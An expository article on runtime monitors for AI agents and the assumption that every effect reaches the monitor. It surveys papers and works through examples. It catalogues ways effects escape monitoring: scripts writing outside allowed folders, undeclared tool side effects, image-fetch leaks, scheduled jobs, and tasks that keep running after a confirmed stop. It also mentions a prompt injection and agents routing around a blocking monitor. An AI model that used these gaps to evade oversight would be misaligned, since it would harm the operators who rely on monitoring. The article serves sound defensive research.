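# The observability assumption in runtime verification of AI agents

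## AI agents, their effects and the monitors that watch them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task step by step and acts on other software. Agents read mailboxes, edit documents, run programs and transfer money. Because an agent chooses its steps while it works, nobody can list them beforehand. One common safeguard is therefore a runtime monitor, a program outside the model that compares the agent's activity with a policy while the agent runs, and either reports a violation or blocks the step that would cause one. The monitor's guarantees hold only if it receives a correct description of every relevant effect of the agent, and receives it before the effect happens if the monitor must block that effect. This premise, called the effect observability assumption, is hard to satisfy for an agent that can run its own programs.

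### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into action. A program called the harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

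Codex has a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the model emits a shell call that prints README.md, and the harness returns the contents to the model. The tool also accepts commands that start whole programs.

An agent's tool calls can change the machine, so its closing message is only part of what it produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the disk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run (the full record of messages, tool calls and results) from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

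A monitor that read only the agent's announcement would be checking the wrong thing, because policies for agents mostly concern effects. An effect is a change or transfer outside the model that the agent's activity causes, such as a file write, a network request or a sent email. Reading a file also counts, since it moves the contents from the disk into the prompt, and they can travel further from there.

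### Events, traces and verdicts

A monitor receives events rather than the effects themselves, and each event records one effect. The trace is the finite sequence of events the monitor has received so far. The policy is the set of rules that determine which effects the agent may cause, in what order and how many times. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict.

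Leucker and Schallhart add a third verdict, inconclusive, to yes and no. They require a monitor to return it for as long as some continuation of the run could still lead to a different answer. Under the rule "never write outside this folder", for example, a single write outside the folder is a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. If every write so far has been inside the folder, the verdict stays inconclusive while the agent is running, because the next write may break the rule.

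Their third value covers cases where the verdict depends on events that have not happened yet. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), addresses a further difficulty, which is that a monitor typically observes only part of what a system does. On this account, the monitor may return a definite verdict only if that verdict is correct for every run compatible with the observations. It therefore has three possible answers: satisfied, violated, and undecidable from the record. It may have to give the third because the run is not over or because the record leaves something out. Waiting until the run ends solves only the first problem.

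### Judging a trace and blocking an effect

Runtime verification, in the strict sense, only judges. It detects violations and ordinarily leaves the running program alone, and it can work either online, event by event, or offline on a stored trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did the latter. They took recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks and replayed them through MonPoly, a general-purpose monitoring program that predates LLM agents. Their monitors read user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and nothing else. One of their five general rules looks like this:

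□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Under this rule, a destructive action on any a always requires an earlier approval of a. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a confirmation function and deletes the record. The replay software drops the two harmless calls and keeps two events, an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly raises no alarm. In another run, the agent exports data without any earlier approval, and MonPoly raises an alarm under the parallel rule for exports.

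On STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one by one, MonPoly flagged the harmful last step in 347. Two other monitoring engines, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, the rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks on agents running GPT-4o, but they also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they fired on 79.2% of the harmless runs. These false alarms came from gaps in the traces, not from errors in the logic. AgentDojo's traces contain no approval events, so every payment looks unapproved, and a rule meant to check a payment's history flags payments in general. If the violation itself had been missing from the trace, the same monitor would have raised no alarm.

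Runtime enforcement goes further and blocks the effect, so the monitor must intercept the agent's action before it is carried out. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) formalises this process. The monitor keeps a state s that summarises whatever matters to the policy, such as which files hold sensitive data. When the agent issues a tool call t, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy function Π then maps s′ to Allow or Block. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If it is Block, the monitor discards s′ and returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else.

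Solko-Breslin and colleagues add a way to handle uncertainty about content. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that one message contains confidential material and 0.25 that a second one does, and the agent is about to send text that draws on both. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately lets the text through, although the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound on the combined risk, without assuming that the two probabilities are independent, and use it to decide whether to block the text. The bound covers uncertainty about the calls the monitor has received, so it gives no probability to an effect that never arrives as a call. Because Δ is a model of what a tool does, the monitor also bases its decision on a calculated state without inspecting the actual one.

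In practice, checking finished traces and stopping calls in progress overlap. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses a single rule language for both. *MENTOR* (2026) places a monitor between the agent and its environment that blocks a forbidden call and returns advice on a permitted one. It also blocks the call that would end the task until the required steps are done. How useful a verdict is for prevention depends on when it comes. In the AgentDojo replay, Kekatos and colleagues found that some rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the rest.

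In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in this area and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study they discuss, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers rate the certainty of most such single-study findings as very low.

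Nearly all these monitors read the sequence of tool calls. How much a call reveals depends on the tool. *Tether* (2026) gives a policy that forbids the agent from uploading a file it has copied from a sensitive one. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the policy can refer to those operations by name. If it has only a general shell, each event is a string of command text, and the policy can only approximate the same intent.

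### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that every action must pass is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write their own programs. He proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for any implementation.

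- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that a user can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, or that it is in fact always invoked.

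Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because most of the operating system ran with it suspended and acted on users' behalf whenever they needed input or output. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism contains between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

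In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider later worked out which policies this type of monitor can enforce. It can enforce only rules whose violations each occur at a definite point in a run, so that the monitor can stop the program just before that point. His standard example forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", but its definition of "send" must include every way the system can send a message, whether obvious or obscure. One of Schneider's assumptions is therefore that the monitor's input is correct and complete. He names complete mediation, the requirement that every relevant effect passes through the monitor first, as one way to ensure this.

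Work on agents has adopted the assumption along with the design. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot bypass or disable their monitor, and that every action the agent takes is a tool call that the monitor verifies first. That may well be true when each of an agent's tools does one narrow thing, but real harnesses are often looser. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools that users connect from other servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

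### A document agent's day

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A law firm runs a document agent under a policy with three rules:

1. The agent may read and write files in one folder and nowhere else.
2. It may email outside counsel only after a person has recorded an approval. An approval covers only the address it names, and any other outside address needs its own.
3. It may send at most ten emails a day.

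The harness keeps a log of tool calls, and the monitor reads that log. Over one day the agent's activity has seven effects.

| No. | What happened | Entry in the tool-call log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a brief in its folder | Read file |
| 2 | The agent writes a summary in its folder | Write file |
| 3 | The agent receives approval to email counsel | Approval, with counsel's address |
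| 4 | The agent emails counsel | Send email, to counsel |
| 5 | The agent runs a script | Run script |
| 6 | The script writes a file outside the folder | None |
| 7 | The agent emails an unapproved address | Send email, to that address |

The log's six entries are accurate, and nobody has deleted or altered any. The harness executed and logged one call to run the script. The script then wrote its file without another tool call, so the harness had nothing more to log. A recorder in the operating system could have registered the write, but this firm has none. In Anderson's terms, the script is part of the security apparatus because it ran without the check, and nobody at the firm has analysed it.

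That evening, an overseer has only the log and the policy to work from. The log's six entries show two emails, one of them to an address that no approval covers, and no write outside the folder. What can the overseer conclude from these entries?

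## The assumption stated exactly, and what follows from it

To conclude anything about the day, the overseer needs a premise that connects the log to what the agent did. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) state this premise in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* and call it the Effect Observability Assumption. They study agents that test websites for security holes. Such an agent has to attack its client's servers but no one else's, so its operator cannot simply forbid attacks. David and colleagues write the operator's limits as a contract, a policy in mathematical form, and prove that a monitor can hold any agent to its contract if the assumption is true.

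### Events, contracts and the five checks

The assumption covers a finite list of effect classes. For web testing there are three: NET for network requests, FS for file access and EXEC for starting a program. Every effect in these classes must correspond to an event that the monitor handles before the effect takes place. Neither the assumption nor the theorem that depends on it covers effects outside these classes.

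An event is a tuple e = ⟨σ, p, t, i⟩, where σ is the effect class, p is a record of parameters, t is the time at which the monitor handles the event and i is the agent's identity. A NET event has as parameters the destination, the port, the transport protocol, the HTTP method (the type of web request, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data) and a size in bytes. An FS event has a path and an access mode (read, write or execute). An EXEC event has the program's arguments and a hash of its file (a short fingerprint of the contents).

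In the running example, an engagement letter sets the limits. The agent may test every subdomain of example.com, using only GET and HEAD requests (HEAD fetches a page's headers without the page) and at most 10,000 of them. It may not touch local files or start programs, and its reports may go only to the operator's dashboard. The contract C turns these sentences into conditions that a program can evaluate. Given the trace τ of events admitted so far, a new event e is admissible, written Adm(e, τ, C), if it passes five checks:

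1. Scope: the target of e lies in the authorised set.
2. Allowed: the class and parameters of e are on the list of allowed effects.
3. Not forbidden: they are not on the list of forbidden effects, which overrides the allowed list.
4. Budget: for every limited resource r, the cost of e plus the cost of all events in τ is at most the budget B(r).
5. Disclosure: e declares a set of flows, each pairing a class of data with a destination, and the contract permits every one of them.

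A trace satisfies the contract, written τ ⊨ C, if each of its events was admissible after the events before it. Only the budget check depends on the earlier events in τ. The other four checks depend only on the new event, so the contract cannot directly express a rule like the law firm's, which requires an approval before an email. Either the contract language needs an extension, or whatever builds the event has to attach the approval to it as a label. In the second case, the monitor relies on the event for history that it does not keep.

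### Six requests from a web-testing agent

David and colleagues follow one agent through six requests.

| Event | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | GET, a list of users on api.example.com | Allow | Passes all five checks |
| e₂ | HEAD, login.example.com | Allow | Passes all five checks |
| e₃ | GET, an admin page on api.example.com | Allow | Passes all five checks |
| e₄ | GET, admin.example-corp.com | Refuse | Target out of scope |
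| e₅ | POST, the login page on api.example.com, with code that attacks its database | Refuse | POST is not an allowed method |
| e₆ | GET, an attacker's server, with collected data | Refuse | Target out of scope, destination not permitted for disclosure |

The server answers e₃ by redirecting the agent to admin.example-corp.com. That name resembles the client's but belongs to a different domain. The redirect does not make e₃ inadmissible, because the request went to an authorised server. To follow the redirect, the agent must make a new request, e₄, which the monitor judges separately. A single action such as "fetch this page" can cause several network requests, so this works only if the monitor receives a separate event for each one.

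The request e₅ goes to an authorised server but fails because of its method. The attack code in its body does not affect the decision, because events do not record the body. Events also do not record which page of a site was requested, so e₁ and e₃ differ only in time and size. A client who wanted to keep the agent away from the admin page would need events that include the page.

The last request came from a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. A page on the client's server contained an instruction to send the agent's findings to the attacker. The monitor refuses the request because of its destination, regardless of why the agent made it. Refused events never enter the trace, so the monitor checks e₄, e₅ and e₆ against the same history, [e₁, e₂, e₃], in which the agent has used three of its 10,000 requests.

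### The theorem and its proof

The monitor is a function. Given an event e and the trace τ so far, it returns Allow if Adm(e, τ, C) holds and Deny otherwise. Let P be any finite sequence of events that an agent proposes, and let Run_C(P) be the sequence that remains after the monitor has dropped the denied ones. For the six requests, Run_C(P) = [e₁, e₂, e₃]. The enforcement theorem is:

For every finite P, Run_C(P) ⊨ C.

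The proof is by induction on the length of P. If P is empty, so is Run_C(P), and an empty trace contains no event that could break the contract. Suppose the claim holds for a sequence P₀, so that τ₀ = Run_C(P₀) satisfies C, and let the agent propose one more event e.

- If e is not admissible after τ₀, the monitor denies it. The result is still τ₀, which satisfies C.
- If e is admissible after τ₀, the monitor appends it. Every event in τ₀ was admissible in its place, and so is e, so the longer trace satisfies C too.

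The agent appears in this argument only as the source of P, and the theorem covers every P. It therefore holds even if a prompt injection has misled the model, someone planted a backdoor in it during training, or it is feigning good behaviour, because in each case the model proposes some finite sequence. A real agent reads the refusals and changes its plans, but by any given moment it has proposed one finite sequence, and the monitor has judged each element using only the event, the trace and the contract.

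The theorem does not guarantee that the agent gets anything done, because a monitor that denied everything would also satisfy it, with an empty trace. But the same induction shows that the monitor defined here passes P unchanged whenever P already satisfies C.

### From the filtered trace to the world

Run_C(P) is the output of a filter, but an operator cares about what happened. Let W be the sequence of effects in the modelled classes that really occurred, each correctly described. The theorem does not mention W. The Effect Observability Assumption connects W to Run_C(P) by stating that every effect in W passed through the monitor as an event and went ahead only because the monitor allowed it, so everything in W is also in Run_C(P). W may be shorter, since an allowed request can still fail, but removing events from a trace cannot break any of the five checks. The theorem and the assumption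 together therefore imply that W ⊨ C.

Without the link, the theorem still holds but the conclusion about W can be false, as the law firm's case shows. Suppose the firm moves its monitor into the harness, where it can block tool calls, and the contract allows the agent to run scripts. The agent proposes the same six calls as before. The monitor blocks the email to the unapproved address and admits the other five, which satisfy the contract, as the theorem guarantees. But the script has written a file outside the folder. That write is in W but not in Run_C(P), so the conclusion about W no longer follows, and in this case it is false.

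David and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply if a tool can bypass the monitor. A single effect that bypasses it is enough to lose the guarantee, because "the agent kept to the contract" is a claim about all effects, and the missing one may be the violation. The monitor is still useful because it refuses the bad calls that reach it, but the firm cannot infer from this that the agent kept to the folder rule.

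*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines the agent as every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives the model, and any process that either of them starts. Mediation is then complete only if none of these processes can act without going through it. By this definition, the script that wrote the file was part of the agent, and the firm was monitoring only one part of its agent.

### What the Lean proof covers

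David and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions of event, contract, admissibility and monitor. Readers therefore need not worry about a mistake in the induction, although that was not the most likely place for an error.

Lean does not check whether those definitions fit a given system, or whether the software that intercepts requests catches all of them. The paper presents the step from Run_C(P) to the real world as a corollary with an explicit condition, and the Lean files do not prove it. Where those files model a deployment, they represent mediation as a true-or-false flag. The proof shows what follows when the flag is true, but an engineer has to check whether it is true of the actual deployment.

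### Three obligations for the deployment

To apply the theorem to a real system, somebody has to meet three obligations, none of which Lean has proved.

Event-mapping completeness requires a correct event for every effect in the modelled classes. A deployment can fail by producing no event, as with the script's file, or by producing a wrong or insufficient one. For example, a recorder in the operating system's kernel can report where an encrypted web request goes but not its HTTP method, so the permitted GET in e₁ and the forbidden POST in e₅ would produce events with the same class, destination and port. The monitor would receive an event for every request but could not apply the rule about methods. For this contract, David and colleagues therefore require interception at a point where the method is readable, such as a tool wrapper, a web proxy or the application before it encrypts the request.

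Even the target needs care, because the operator writes a domain pattern while the monitor compares network addresses and ports. A compiler has to translate the pattern into addresses and ports, and the translation goes out of date when a domain name starts to point to a different address.

The second obligation, mediation coverage, requires that each event reach the monitor before its effect takes place, and that the effect cannot go ahead after a denial. The law firm's original arrangement fails this requirement in the case of the email to the unapproved address, even though the mapping is perfect. The log records the email correctly, but the monitor reads the log after the harness has sent it. *PACE* (2026), which describes a mediator that tracks where an agent's data came from, adds that the decision must still be current when the call goes out. In its design, the system rechecks the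 proposal and the policy version at that moment, and sends only the call that the mediator approved.

Disclosure extraction concerns the fifth check and requires the event to declare every disclosure that the deployment has chosen to model. A deployment can meet this requirement without controlling any disclosures. If a developer registers an email tool but models no flows for it, the set of declared flows is empty, so the fifth check has nothing to test and every email passes it. The theorem also does not cover anything concealed in the contents of an allowed message.

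### Observing an effect and being able to stop it

The observability assumption also requires control, which its name doesn't suggest. Schneider distinguished the two requirements: his monitor needs correct and complete input, and it needs enough power over the program to prevent its next step. In his example, a rule says that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The monitor can't enforce this rule because it would have to stop time, although the rule looks enforceable because each violation happens at a definite moment. If the limit counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

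Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory. They divide a system's actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can merely register. Clock ticks are only observable, and so are failures. They then compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
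- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

The first policy is enforceable because the monitor can respond to a failure by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The second policy is not enforceable. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the policy still holds, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. The fourth tick violates the policy, but the monitor cannot refuse a tick. Roughly, a policy is enforceable if every violation occurs at an action the monitor can refuse. The monitor can still use only-observable actions to decide what to refuse, as it does with the failure in the first policy.

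The law firm's rules differ in the same way. A monitor can neither give nor prevent a lawyer's approval of an email address, but the approval rule can still be enforceable because the violation is sending the email. What a monitor can do about the folder rule depends on the firm's equipment. If the firm installs a recorder that reports each file write just after it happens, the script's write becomes observable but remains uncontrollable. The overseer would learn of the violation that evening and could put things right, but no verdict would have prevented it. That may be all the firm wants for auditing, but the enforcement theorem requires the stronger condition of controllability.

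Some relevant events will always be outside a safeguard's control. In the running example of *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), an agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. A safeguard can suppress the system's own events but not a user's edits, so it has to check the application again before the agent relies on the old result.

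For other effects, *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can defer its decision as well as allow or block the effect. It applies a file write to a copy that only the agent can see, lets the agent continue, and later commits the write or discards it. Deferring does not work for a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a page, so the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

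Controlling actions in advance also limits how accurately events can describe them. An event that must reach the monitor before its effect can only describe what is about to happen. For example, the size field in a NET event is a label set in advance that covers only the request. Counting the bytes of the response would require a second event after the response arrives. A record made afterwards could describe the actual result, but it would come too late to prevent anything. The assumption requires a description that is both early and correct, which is easy to provide for "send this text to this address" and very hard for "run this script".

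### The same premise in other work

Several other papers from 2026 prove guarantees for monitored agents, and each has a version of this premise. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted material. An agent counts as secure if prompt injection lets an attacker learn nothing that the attacker could not also have learned from a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor and never obeys injected instructions. The proofs are machine-checked and run to about 31,600 lines. They apply to a system that meets seven assumptions:

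- Trusted execution: a trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or alter its steps.
- Complete mediation: the model has no route to a tool or an untrusted source except through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Mediated reads: untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Silent denials: a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
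- Limited observation: the attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps.
- Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

Complete mediation and mediated reads assume much the same thing as the Effect Observability Assumption, with more emphasis on inputs. Most of the other assumptions are included because Dongol asks what an attacker can learn. Under the contracts of David and colleagues, a refused event leaves the trace unchanged. But if the refusal produces an error message that an outsider can read, information has still left the system.

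The condition "one request at a time" prevents an agent from exceeding a budget through parallel calls. Suppose the law firm's agent has sent nine of its ten permitted emails and issues two more calls in parallel. If the monitor checks both against the same history of nine, both pass, and the agent sends eleven. The theorem avoids this problem because P is a sequence, so a harness that runs calls in parallel has to put them in order before the monitor checks them.

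According to Dongol, the assumptions of complete mediation and mediated reads hold when the harness itself executes every call and fetch and checks each one first, as in the AgentDojo benchmark. They fail if the agent runs a browser that the monitor does not mediate or retrieves memories from earlier sessions. Even when every call passes through a checkpoint, the record may lack something a policy refers to. AgentDojo's traces contained no approval events, which caused false alarms in the replay by Kekatos and colleagues.

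Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language whose monitor has a core with proofs in Lean. The core checks each call before a Python layer invokes the tool. Among other things, the application must correctly describe each tool and its effects, classify data sources, define the rules for trusted lookups and issue approvals. The Python layer must translate the policy faithfully and run exactly the call that the core approved. Tools must perform only the effects they declare, and all relevant sends and writes must pass through a point that the policy models.

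An experiment by Shivakumar and colleagues shows why the declarations matter. They registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performs, and the monitor admitted an undeclared deletion. The call had arrived on time, and the verified core had applied its rules correctly, but the tool's description was false. Event mapping was therefore incomplete even though the monitor mediated every call.

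The soundness result for mediation in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) depends on this condition because it assumes true "effect contracts", which describe what an operation does. Wei and Xiong would recheck these contracts whenever a tool changes version, since its behaviour can change while its interface stays the same. Alglave and Cousot likewise require that event records match what the components returned, that the checks imply the policy, and that a guard applies those checks. The papers differ in their mathematics and in the attacks they consider, but both proofs assume a true description at a checkpoint that the agent cannot avoid.

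### Does the assumption beg the question?

The result can look circular. The monitor admits only admissible events, so every admitted event is admissible, and the assumption adds that no other effects occur. An agent might break its contract by acting outside the monitor's reach, and the theorem rules this out only by assuming that it cannot happen.

This objection is right about a vendor who cites the machine-checked proof as evidence that a particular product is safe, because the vendor has assumed the point in dispute. But the premises of every valid proof already contain its conclusion, and a proof is useful when people can establish the premises more easily than the conclusion. Here the conclusion concerns everything a language model might do while reading text that an attacker may have written. The assumption concerns the routes by which programs on a machine can reach files, other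 programs and the network, and the accuracy of the software that describes what passes along them. People built and configured those routes, and they can list and test them. David and colleagues therefore present their result as a transfer of trust, in which an operator has to trust the monitor, the points of interception and the contract, but not the model.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) presents a gate, built outside the agent's software, that has to admit every side effect. Khan states that its guarantees require every path that can cause a side effect to go through the gate. For network traffic, two routes enforced by the kernel meet this condition. Shared files, messages between local programs and shared memory fall outside the guarantee unless the deployer adds further restrictions. An engineer can check the condition channel by channel, and a single effect without a matching event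 refutes it, whereas nobody can examine a model's intentions this way.

This reply holds only if the trusted part is small enough for people to inspect, which was Anderson's third requirement. The five checks are tiny, but the software that feeds them has to parse requests, resolve names to addresses, normalise file paths, compute hashes and identify disclosures. David and colleagues leave all of that software outside their core theorem, and Shivakumar and colleagues likewise say that none of their results verifies the complete integration. The contract may also be wrong, in which case the monitor will enforce the mistake.

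The proof does not depend on the agent's behaviour, but whether its assumption holds can. On a day when the document agent runs no scripts, the law firm's log might well cover every effect, and the mapping from effects to events would be complete for that day, but only because of what the agent happened to choose. To rely on the theorem in advance, the firm needs the assumption to hold for everything the agent could do, including every program it could write and start. No general procedure can decide for every such program whether it will attempt a forbidden effect, so the firm has to restrict what a script can reach instead of counting on predicting what it will do.

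## The difference between what an agent requests and what happens

To know whether a monitor's decision about a call still covers what the call does, somebody has to compare two sets of effects. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define both. For an action a, Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified as part of the request. Eff(S, a) is the set of effects that a produces when it runs in state S, which includes the model, the harness, its memory and tools, the phase of the task and the controls around the agent. The monitor's decision covers what happens only if

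Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).

In other words, an action may have only the effects that the monitor counted as part of the request. In the law firm's case, Req(a) for the script contained the start of one program, but Eff(S, a) also contained a write outside the folder, so the condition failed.

The state S appears in the formula because the same call can have different effects at different times. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, gives an example. An agent's task depended on the working directory carrying over between calls, but the service started each call afresh. The agent's file ended up in the workspace root, and no tool reported an error. A monitor that assumed the intended directory would have approved one path while the tool wrote to another.

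In the model of Zhang and Zhang, the user fixes a ceiling B, a set of effects that the agent may never exceed. At any moment some part P of that ceiling is active, and the monitor admits an action only if Req(a) lies within P. If the condition holds, then

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B,

and everything that happens stays under the ceiling. Without the first inclusion, the other two concern only requests.

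Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which what an agent requests differs from what happens. A coding agent may edit source files and run tests locally, and it has no network tool. During the session, the harness reloads its configuration with a new network service and does not notify the monitor. The agent then runs the tests as usual, but their output now goes to the new server. Req(a) contains a local test run, but Eff(S, a) also contains a transmission to the outside. The monitor applies its rule correctly every time, yet each test run adds another forbidden effect, so the number of forbidden effects has no upper limit. The case is a mathematical construction, and Zhang and Zhang measured no products, so it does not show how often this happens.

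Comparing tool lists before and after would not catch every such change, since the remote service behind an unchanged wrapper may switch to a different implementation. Zhang and Zhang require the monitor's estimate of possible effects to include everything the agent could do, but they don't require the monitor to know the full state, which would be infeasible. An estimate that includes too many effects is safe, but it makes the monitor refuse some harmless actions, sometimes many. For a script with free access to the disk, for example, the only safe Req(a) includes writes to every folder, so a monitor applying the law firm's folder rule would have to refuse every script.

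### Calls that do more or less than they report

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server offers tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The model picks a tool by its description and cannot see the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, applied much the same subset condition to these descriptions, requiring that the code produce no effect that the description leaves out. Their LLM-based checker examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, about a quarter of them mainly for undeclared side effects. Most of the rest had a mismatch in function, often because the code lacked a feature that the description listed. One tool was described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an external service.

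Shi and colleagues checked a sample of 400 tools by hand and found that 96% of the checker's alarms were correct, so the total is probably about right. But it counts tools, and gives little indication of how often agents call the faulty ones. A monitor that relies on the tool's description will approve the PDF conversion without accounting for the upload. An operator can instead derive Req(a) from the code.

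A call can also do nothing and still return a success code. Some command-line programs prompt the user before they act, but an agent's harness often closes the program's input, so no answer can arrive. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 such commands with closed input. Eighteen (11.5%) returned a success code without performing the requested action. For example, a Docker command that should delete unused data removed nothing. Twelve others went ahead without the confirmation they would normally request. The 11.5% figure applies to commands that prompt the user, not to commands in general.

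An empty Eff(S, a) satisfies the subset condition. That is enough for a pure prohibition, because a deletion that never happened breaks no rule against deleting, but it is not enough for a rule with a precondition. Suppose the law firm required a backup before every deletion. If the backup command returned a success code but copied nothing, the monitor would add a backup to its trace and then permit the deletion. When a rule requires one action before another, the firm therefore also needs the converse condition, that the first action's requested effect actually occurred.

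In the opposite case, an action takes effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes agents that retry in this situation and so perform the action twice. As a remedy, it tests a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists before retrying. A monitor enforcing the law firm's limit of ten emails a day can undercount if it counts only reported successes. Counting attempts avoids this, but the agent may then use up its allowance on emails that were never sent.

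### Effects that have no tool call of their own

The script's write did not appear in the law firm's log because a program's own actions are not tool calls. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSpy* that a log with one entry per action also omits whatever a helper script reads and every server it connects to. Agents with shell access normally work through such programs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a tool call starts a shell, which then starts the program that does the work. Monitoring only the agent's original process misses most operations that matter for security.

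An agent can cause effects without making a tool call. Suppose the document agent ends its task with a message to a lawyer that embeds an image hosted on a web server. The lawyer's application fetches the image to display the message, so the server's owner learns at least that somebody opened it. The harness executes nothing, because a final message only ends the loop. A monitor that reads tool calls therefore has no action to check and no Req(a) to compare with the effect.

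Fetching is an effect even when nobody means to send anything. The strongest attacker in Dongol's model can notice when the agent reads from a server that the attacker runs. The lawyer's application, not the agent, fetches the picture, but the server still receives the request. The firm could either extend the monitor to cover the display of messages or stop the application from loading remote content.

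### Delayed effects and where an agent's effects end

Suppose the document agent uses the computer's scheduler to run a program that tidies the case files every night. The call finishes at once and changes only the schedule. The program deletes and renames files later, when the system is in a state that nobody could know when the monitor approved the call. If a colleague edits the program in the meantime, the job will do something else. Similarly, an agent can commit a function to a shared repository today that a build server runs tomorrow.

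Work commonly continues after a call ends. Yang and colleagues examined session logs from six developers, containing 52,953 shell calls. The agents had issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still running. Of the 81 calls that the harness cut off at a time limit, 27 were loops in which the agent was waiting for a build, a pipeline or a background task.

Whether a file deletion counts as the agent's violation depends on which effects are attributed to the agent. There are three obvious limits. Under a direct-cause limit, only effects that the harness itself carries out count. Under a session limit, everything the agent and its programs do counts until the session closes. Under a process-tree limit, the effects of every program the agent started, directly or through other programs, count for as long as that program runs.

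| Effect | Direct cause | Same session | Same process tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script writes a file while its call is running | No | Yes | Yes |
| A background program writes a file after the session has closed | No | No | Yes |
| The scheduler starts the agent's job at night | No | No | No |
| A build server runs the agent's code the next day | No | No | No |

Limiting an agent's effects to those it directly causes would make the law firm's log complete by definition, because the script's write would no longer count as the agent's effect. The firm should reject that limit, as any client would.

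A session limit handles the script but makes responsibility depend on timing. *Richard* (2026) is a voice assistant that runs longer tasks in the background. Ending a session does not cancel those tasks, and cancelling a task does not undo what it has already written to other systems. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found that even an explicit stop could fail. A task's identifier sometimes referred to a wrapper around the process, so the agent could receive confirmation of a stop while the process kept running. They also found that a scheduled task could survive when a user resumed an earlier session.

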